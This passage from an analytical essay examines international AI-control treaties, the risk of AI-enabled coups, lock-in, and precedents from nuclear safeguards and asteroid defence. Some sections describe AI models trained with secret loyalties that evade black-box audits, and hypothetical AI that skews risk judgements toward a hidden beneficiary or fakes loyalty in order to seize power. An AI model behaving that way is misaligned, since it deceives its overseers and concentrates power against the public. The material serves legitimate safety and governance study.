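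The agreement also concentrates on training rather than on running finished models. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Once a model can do AI research, inspectors must check what people ask it to do as well as how it was trained. Scher and colleagues warn that this gets harder the longer governments wait, and may eventually become impossible.

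### Espionage, unequal power and existing developers

Inspections could become a cover for espionage. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training site. At sensitive facilities, it allows more automated checks and less foreign access, but these include military data centres, where a state could most easily hide a violation. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, unfiltered. A French company would therefore have to assume that both governments would learn how it trained its models, though neither could take the models. An AI inspector that reported only whether a site complied would protect the company better, but none is ready.

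The draft also gives the strongest states power over everyone else. Other countries could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country outside the agreement, the Council would review the attack, and the United States could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but a training run is not an armed attack, and the article applies "if an armed attack occurs".

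Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that the Council could admit others. They add that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, so written conditions for such attacks might restrain them. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason for smaller countries to accept rules they cannot change. Some might join to keep access to AI chips, and others to avoid sanctions.

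Existing developers would gain an advantage too. OpenAI and Google could go on selling the large models they had already trained, while a newcomer could not legally train a comparable one. Openly released models would weaken this advantage, because anyone can download and run them. The draft's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, and companies would lobby hard for those exceptions, but the draft doesn't license favoured companies to continue the race, as a milder treaty might.

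Some also doubt that a treaty is the right remedy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that their case for a treaty, and for enacting it now, is much less fully argued than their case that the danger is real. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, because chips would spread, secret sites would multiply, and a dangerous system might already exist by the time governments acted. Whether states can agree on a treaty is a separate question. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because compliance is harder to verify.

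### Calls to slow down in 2026

Support for slowing AI became more prominent in 2026. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, though this doesn't show that they would support foreign inspectors.

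The American government has preferred voluntary measures. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors who learn to check AI companies might later be useful to treaty inspectors. But the accord does not limit training or bind any Chinese company.

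Cooperation between the United States and China has been modest. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two governments planned to share ways of testing advanced AI, but that their emergency mechanism for AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Scher and colleagues' staged plan for a treaty begins with joint declarations and direct communication of this kind. The later stages look remote, because Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI at the same summit, as Interfax-Ukraine's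 *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports.

American chip policy could make verification easier or harder. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Keeping chips in few countries makes them easier to count. But the American treasury secretary says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, sales records from Nvidia and TSMC will no longer show where the world's AI chips are, and inspectors will also need access to Chinese factories.

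## How control of such a system could become control of a country or the world

An agency that enforced a worldwide limit on AI would know where the important chips were, could send people into guarded sites, and could shut down equipment over its owners' objections. These powers would also help someone take over a government. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could seize power illegitimately by using advanced AI in place of human supporters. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They write about AI in companies, armies and governments rather than AI built to prevent extinction, but most of their argument applies to both.

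Much of this is reasoning about hypothetical scenarios. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the three authors said in April 2025 that every risk factor they described would require AI far more capable than any that existed then. The main exceptions are experiments in which researchers deliberately gave AI models hidden aims, and studies such as *AI-tocracy*, which provides evidence that facial recognition helps the Chinese police contain protest.

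### Why rulers have needed soldiers and officials

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to arrest crowds, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. These people may desert, leak plans or do the job badly. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

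AI could weaken this check even if it replaced only some of these people. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI takes over the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. The plotters also wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. After a coup, machines could replace striking workers and eventually even the ruler's own allies.

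An automated force could also make coups harder. Human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and a robot that reliably refused to fire on peaceful demonstrators would be an improvement. Much depends on whom the builders train the machines to obey, whether anyone can check this, and who else has equally good machines.

### AI that obeys an institution's leaders

Forethought's first risk factor is AI that openly serves whoever leads an institution. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The builders train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations.

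An AI built for global safety would have a worse version of this problem, because it would have to act quickly, often on secret evidence. Suppose the director of a treaty agency tells its AI that a political movement is hiding a deadly pathogen, and orders it to cut off the movement's communications and detain its leaders. Publishing the evidence might help others make the pathogen, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the AI waits for a court, it may be too late to stop a real attack, but if it acts without one, the director can have almost anybody arrested by falsely claiming that they have a pathogen.

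### AI with a hidden beneficiary

A secret loyalty would not appear in the system's published instructions. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is the head of a leading AI company who has replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI systems. He could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones. An army that carefully tested a finished system might then have to find tampering done years before it ordered the system.

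An AI with such a loyalty could give its beneficiary power without violence. If it approved research projects around the world, it could do otherwise honest work for years while rating his projects as slightly safer than they were and his competitors' as slightly more dangerous. He would end up with the most powerful AI, and each decision would look like a defensible judgement about risk.

### AI that nobody else can match

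If many groups had equally good AI, each could help stop the others from taking over. Forethought expects access to become more concentrated because training costs are rising, because the first company to automate AI research might leave its rivals behind, and because governments might merge several projects into one. Access could also narrow within a company, which might keep its most dangerous systems from the public and most of its staff while its chief executive demanded to use them without monitoring. A small group whose AI had superhuman hacking skills might seize control of an army's robots. It might also use the AI to design new weapons and have automated factories build them, with no human workers to raise the alarm.

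Safety measures can concentrate power by design. If a treaty let its own agency build powerful AI and forbade everyone else to, the agency might soon have abilities that no government could match or even evaluate. A pivotal act that destroyed rival projects would give the company behind it the same advantage. The MIRI draft largely avoids this by applying its limits on new training to everyone, although it leaves the United States and China with a lot of power over other countries.

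These dangers also reinforce one another. A company head with an obedient AI workforce can easily plant secret loyalties in AI systems, and auditors whose AI is weaker than his may be unable to find them. A secretly loyal AI adviser could do much better work for him than for everyone else. An AI that had only pretended to be loyal could also help him into power and then take it from him.

### What tests of hidden loyalties have found

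Training can give an AI model a hidden aim that ordinary questioning may not reveal. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular cue could survive further safety training. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had some researchers train models with hidden objectives and others try to find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examine a model's internal workings can recover such objectives, but that asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions.

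Lamerton and Roger trained small, openly available models to favour one politician in certain conversations. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, and hardly ever in others. Auditors who did not know the politician's name could not expose this loyalty with any of five ways of questioning the models, even when they knew what triggered it. When they knew the name, the best method succeeded 17% of the time on one model, and many combinations of method and model never worked. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better. It identified a planted example even when such examples made up only about 3% of the data, though two of its three strongest alarms were false.

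With a 17% success rate per attempt, 20 attempts would expose the loyalty about 98% of the time if they were independent. Auditors of a global safety system could try this with 1,000 suspects, from the developer's executives to heads of state, in only 20,000 conversations. But the success rate was no more than about 3% for models whose planted examples were a small share of their training data. Auditors might then have to try every suspect with every possible trigger. With 1,000 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 20 million conversations.

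These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and their loyalty affected only what they told users. Lamerton and Roger did not test whether a model could pursue a long secret plan, and they did not inspect the models' internal workings. Their experiments are good evidence that questioning a model is a poor way to audit it if used alone. The experiments do not show whether a guardian AI could hide a loyalty from auditors with full access to it and its training data, or whether a more careful attacker could also disguise that data.

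### Losing control without a coup

Legislatures and the public can also lose control without anyone breaking the rules. Forethought warns that during a war, pandemic or natural disaster, a head of state might introduce AI under emergency powers with little scrutiny from either. People can see when a flood has ended, but they may not be able to tell when a threat of extinction has. If ten years pass without an engineered pandemic, officials can say that their powers prevented one, critics can say that there was never much danger, and the record will fit both claims.

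Emergency powers could lapse unless a legislature renewed them, like emergency changes to the limits in the MIRI draft. Officials would then have to justify keeping them. But legislators who ended the powers would take the blame for any later attack, while those who renewed them would risk very little.

Dependence on one supplier can have a similar effect. If a country's disease surveillance, power grid and police all ran on one company's AI, replacing it might take years and leave the country exposed in the meantime. The company could then win many arguments about prices or rules just by threatening to withdraw it. Forethought imagines a worse case, in which most of an army's officers take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack into it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so officers who would have resisted together each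 give up.

Citizens may also stop understanding how their government reaches its decisions. Politicians could ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that elections might continue while citizens become less able to understand or criticise what the government does. A ban on a line of research might rest on millions of simulations that no person could check. Another AI could summarise them, but the public would then have to trust the summary.

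Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if nobody planned it and AI never became suddenly more capable. People influence institutions directly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because institutions need their work. States have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century.

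If AI did most of the work, governments would get more of their money from AI companies and less from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their people. A finance minister who got most of her revenue from data centres would have a stronger financial reason to improve their electricity supply than to improve schools. Companies and governments that kept people in charge for their own sake might lose to competitors that did not. The winners could use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour. A safety system that could predict unrest and stop it early would remove one of the last ways for people to resist.

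The comparison with oil states shows that this outcome is not inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the organised opposition such a change would provoke. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

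Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that resistance is hard because economic, political and cultural pressures strengthen one another. Jedlička is right that this leaves open who would resist and how well, but resistance wouldn't necessarily preserve human influence. Forethought notes that social upheaval has been linked to a higher risk of coups, and a frightened government could use unrest to justify extending its emergency powers. His objection therefore weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth more than the claim that people could lose control.

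### How a treaty could become permanent

Bad regimes have always ended eventually. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of the reasons why. The result would be *lock-in*, in which a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Their argument does not depend on a dictator. Suppose most of the world's major powers sign a treaty that bans certain weapons of mass destruction, and create an AI-run institution to enforce it. The institution could last in the following way:

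1. It stores the treaty together with AI systems that have learned in detail what the founders meant, so that they can apply it to cases the founders never imagined. Copies in many places protect against accidents. If each of nine independent copies has a 1% chance of an error in a particular place, most of them will be wrong there only about once in 80 million times.
2. AI systems do all the work of enforcement, so the institution does not depend on officials who may have other loyalties.
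3. When a hard case arises, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original system, tells it the relevant facts and asks for its judgement. It can also take a majority vote among several copies. Both methods limit the gradual drift of values.
4. It uses its military and economic dominance to stop anyone from building forbidden weapons or a rival institution.

Earlier regimes lacked several of these advantages. A worldwide institution, like Bostrom's singleton, would have no foreign enemies such as those that ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. If AI ran it, it would also have no succession crises. Avoiding those crises may matter less than it seems, since the paper cites an estimate that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

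An extinction treaty would need many of the powers in the fourth step from the start, even if its founders had no wish to rule for ever. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, making the arrangement last much longer might take few extra resources. They would also have an honest reason to want it to be permanent, because if a weapon could end humanity, a ban that lapsed for a single year might lead to disaster.

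The people most worried about extinction would therefore see an amendment clause as a weakness. A future majority could use it to lift a ban that had become pointless, but could also use it to legalise research that was still dangerous, which would raise the AI Nanny's problem again. The founders might decide to trust the enforcing AI more than they trusted their descendants.

They might also have to write the text quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, expects AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It warns that a world constitution could preserve its own mistakes, but it also argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before this acceleration begins. Early negotiators don't know who will be strongest, which makes fair terms easier to accept, but they also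 know much less about the technology they are regulating.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in for millions of years would be feasible, but don't claim that it is likely. They are fairly confident that a dominant institution could store its goals and defend itself, but less sure that AI systems could keep the same goals indefinitely. A blogger who had earlier argued that AI might make societies stable for billions of years concedes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his case was "pretty hand-wavy". But a regime that lasted only several centuries could still do enormous damage, and would demand much less of the technology.

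The three authors suggest designing an institution so that only a few approved processes, such as democratic voting, can change it. This is better than a fixed text because mistakes can still be corrected. It works only if voters can still think and organise freely, which would be hard to guarantee if the enforcing AI also watched them or supplied their information.

### Audits, laws and divided control

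An audit for secret loyalties has to go well beyond talking to the finished model. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings, training data, code and records of code changes. Different teams should control different stages of development, so that no executive can plant a loyalty alone. Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of the model straight after training and store it in several places. A later mismatch would show that somebody had altered the model, but the check would miss a loyalty planted during training, because the loyalty would already be in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

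Builders could also train AI systems to obey the law, even when their commanders tell them to break it. This would stop a crude coup, but an ambitious leader may have the law changed first or find a loophole. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each claim the law is on their side. A worldwide system would also have to choose between the laws of different countries. If it followed only its founding treaty, whoever decided what the treaty meant would control the system.

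Control over the system can be split, as with Critch and Krueger's committees. Forethought suggests that large military AI systems should act only with the approval of several officials, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, each officer could command only a small group of machines, so that a general would still need human subordinates. These rules restore some of the dependence on other people that protects countries now, but they also restore some of the delay, and an official who wants to remove the rules can always cite an emergency.

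*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it to train them. It tells the models to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

The rule does not govern the models that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website. That is a serious gap, since a refusal could matter most in the military. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the document does not specify who must approve changes to it, though he thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend. An article in Lawfare points out that a real constitution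 limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do.

How the models would behave is also uncertain. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* describes the expected behaviour as extremely unclear when the people giving orders have no right to do so, for example because they have stolen the model. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes it as still unclear whether training on written principles robustly prevents misuse. The model would also have to judge which orders are illegitimate. The director of a treaty agency would say that the treaty made every order legitimate. An AI that accepted this claim too easily would help a usurper, but too much suspicion could lead it to refuse orders to stop a real pandemic.

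A published rule still has some value, because outsiders can compare the models' behaviour with it and employees can object if the company drops it. But a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Forethought replies that some would-be dictators are opportunists who wouldn't try unless power were within easy reach. Leaders also have a reason to agree on protections early, while they don't know which of them will gain the advantage, though that reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.

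### Several suppliers and a shared flaw

Buying AI from several companies protects against one compromised supplier but, as with AI advisers, much less well if they share a flaw. Suppose three suppliers each have a 10% chance that somebody has compromised their system. If the risks are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If they all depend on the same flawed component, the chance is close to 10%. The next table keeps each supplier's total risk at 10% but varies how much of it comes from a flaw they share.

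| Chance of a flaw shared by all three | Chance that all three fail together |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the systems were fully independent. Forethought warns that having separate companies make military robots offers little protection if they all design the robots with one company's AI.

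Adding suppliers also increases the chance that somebody compromises at least one, so the rule for combining them matters as much as their number. If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of three is compromised is 27%. If each supplier's AI controls a third of an army's robots, and a third is enough for a coup, then three suppliers are worse than one. If the system acts only when at least two of the three agree, an attacker must compromise at least two, which has a 2.8% chance of happening.

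### The case against spreading powerful AI

Spreading powerful AI makes it harder for one group to take over, but it also gives more people the means to cause the catastrophe the system is supposed to prevent. Suppose each organisation with an AI that can design pathogens has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing it or letting somebody steal it. The yearly chance that this happens at least once is 9.6% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. Forethought accepts that a single project could also reduce racing between developers, invest more in safety and guard its models better. It still recommends against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

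Who should have access probably depends on the capability. Strategic advice is useful to an opposition party as well as a president, and nobody could use it to kill millions directly, so Forethought would share it widely. It would give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, under close monitoring, and restrict weapons design to a small group that several government bodies supervise. An AI that can design a pandemic virus belongs in this last category, since a single misuse could kill millions.

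Judges and opposition legislators could supervise an agency's use of AI by inspecting its records, even if they couldn't run the system themselves. They would need the expertise to understand those records and the authority to stop any misuse they found. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to spread data centres and access across democratic countries would make it harder for one of those countries to dominate the rest. But countries outside the arrangement might see it as an alliance against them and build their own systems.

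Governments could also try to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone, including themselves. Forethought warns that this requires guardrails nobody can get around. If the guardrails failed, the first person to get around them might have a capability that nobody else had.

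## Two precedents: nuclear control and asteroid defence

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if every other country agreed never to build any. An international body would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The plan failed, and the weaker system that replaced it has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years. Asteroid defence has caused much less conflict. Astronomers already use telescopes and software to look for objects large enough to cause human extinction, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

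### The Baruch Plan

The American plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the report said inspection alone would not be enough. The report proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all uranium mines and refineries and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

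Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he proposed to introduce control in stages, roughly as follows:

1. Countries adopt a charter that sets out the Authority's powers and the order of the later stages.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
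3. It runs every dangerous plant itself, and licenses and inspects the rest.
4. Once the controls and penalties are working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining knowledge.

International ownership would have made inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The Authority would also have had the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could recognise misuse only if it knew more than anyone else.

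Baruch's main addition was punishment for violators. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto action against an offender, and he wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which would leave no time for a long debate. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

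### Why the two powers did not agree

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and its laboratories while the United States still had its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their secrets about research and uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that other countries were not arming.

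Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have solved this. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have frightened the Soviets, with some reason. In the late 1940s, American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they struggled to choose targets there, and inspectors' reports could have provided the missing information.

Neither government wanted a deal very much. American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe, and most expected to keep their monopoly for many years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and firmly opposed foreign inspectors. At the end of 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council,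 so its abstention effectively ended the plan.

Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one who thinks Baruch may have designed it as propaganda, whereas the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe believe the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was sincere, but that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for show. Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet atomic spying hardened American policy.

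The Soviets may have been less rigid than they once seemed. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed the least inclination to change its position. But cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. This was a change on paper, though the veto would presumably have applied and, according to the article, Stalin may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They also warn that a single case cannot show that such plans always fail.

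Some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept it or have its atomic facilities bombed. His proposal was close to what AI researchers now call a pivotal act. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Zaidi and Dafoe think even a limited strike would probably have started a general war that killed millions.

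### Inspection without international ownership

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a much weaker successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly expanded the agency's role. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. They also had to accept IAEA *safeguards*, which are checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

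This system dropped the two boldest parts of the Baruch Plan. Countries own their nuclear plants, and punishment depends on the Security Council, where the veto still applies. The system was easier to accept because the strongest states had to give up very little.

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

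Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use.

Measurements are never exact, however. If a large plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. A loss would have to exceed about 3.3 standard errors, or roughly 260 kg, for the IAEA to have a 95% chance of noticing it with a 5% false alarm rate. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seal containers and take stock more often. They wipe surfaces with cloths too, because enrichment leaves microscopic particles that can reveal undeclared work.

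### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq showed that careful accounting of declared nuclear material can miss a secret programme. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium elsewhere, including in buildings they did not visit at the same research centre they were inspecting. They learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which countries disclose more and inspectors can visit more places, but joining it is voluntary. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It was right, but the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

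In North Korea, the inspectors detected the problem but nobody managed to stop it. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006.

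Iran had declared most of its enriched uranium before Israel, and later the United States, bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency cannot establish how much is left or where it is. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, adds that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant.

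Bombing the sites may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it also led to the loss of inspections, the best source of information about the programme. Some inspectors returned to undamaged sites in 2025. By November 2026 they could visit only the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran was making their return conditional on a wider political deal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026) also quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister, who suspected that inspections of the bombed sites would help measure how well American weapons had worked. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about inspectors in 1946. Bombing data centres as a last resort to enforce a limit on AI would probably lead to a similar loss of access.

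The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. In June 2026 its board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Weiss reports that a referral followed in September, though Grossi did not mention one when he listed the board's resolutions in November.

The treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards helped, but so did alliances that protected countries such as Germany and Japan, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

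### Watching for asteroids

The asteroid that wiped out most dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide. Astronomers have probably found every near-Earth asteroid of that size, and about 95% of those wider than one kilometre, which could cause a worldwide disaster. None of the known ones is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Asteroids wider than 140 metres could devastate a region, and by 2025 astronomers had found a little under half of an estimated 25,000. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to catalogue and might give only months or a few years of warning.

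The search for dangerous asteroids is mostly automated. Robotic telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software picks out points that have moved. A clearing house in the United States collects the sightings, and American and European programs calculate each object's possible paths. People check the important results and arrange further observations.

Two groups set up following UN recommendations in 2013 connect these results to governments. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object wider than ten metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, starts considering missions if the object is also wider than about 50 metres and could arrive within 50 years, but it can only recommend them.

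Both groups responded to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. A month later, the calculated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, so it could have destroyed a city but posed no threat of extinction. The network issued a public warning on 29 January. The planning group decided it was too early to recommend a mission, and astronomers booked time on larger telescopes. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to almost nothing within a week.

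A good system should often produce a rise and fall like that. Suppose an asteroid's possible positions are spread evenly along a line 410,000 km long. Earth is 12,700 km wide and covers 3.1% of the line, so the chance of impact is 3.1%. If new observations halve the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 6.2%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. If later observations show that Earth is not on the line, the chance drops to zero. Astronomers explained this publicly while the figure was rising, which probably helped prevent panic and a hasty mission.

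NASA had already tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, at roughly six kilometres per second. The impact shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes, while NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. Rubble thrown off by the impact added to the push, so Dimorphos received about 3.6 times as much momentum as the spacecraft carried.

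The impact changed its speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, but even a small push adds up. If an asteroid gets a push along its direction of travel *t* years before it would hit, a common approximation for how far it will have moved from its original path is

distance ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

Changing an asteroid's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second would shift it about 2,600 km in ten years. Shifting it by Earth's radius, 6,400 km, would require a change of about 6.7 millimetres per second with ten years' warning, or ten times that with one year's warning.

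### The deflection dilemma

Deflection technology could also be used as a weapon. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could push another one towards it. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they called the impact risk real but the technology even more dangerous. According to Skeptic, Sagan illustrated the worry with the ancient Sicilian city of Camarina, whose people drained a marsh to improve their health, after which enemies attacked across the dry ground.

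The dilemma is serious because near misses far outnumber impacts. If Earth's gravity is ignored, about 100 asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits it. A system that could move asteroids that far could therefore turn about 100 of them into weapons for every impact it could prevent.

The natural danger is also very small. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a one in 5,000 chance per century. Since astronomers have found about 95% of asteroids this size and ruled out impacts from them in the next hundred years, the remaining chance is about one in 100,000. Even if a permanent deflection system removed all of that risk, it would make a catastrophe more likely if the chance of somebody misusing it to cause an impact of the same size was above one in 100,000 per century.

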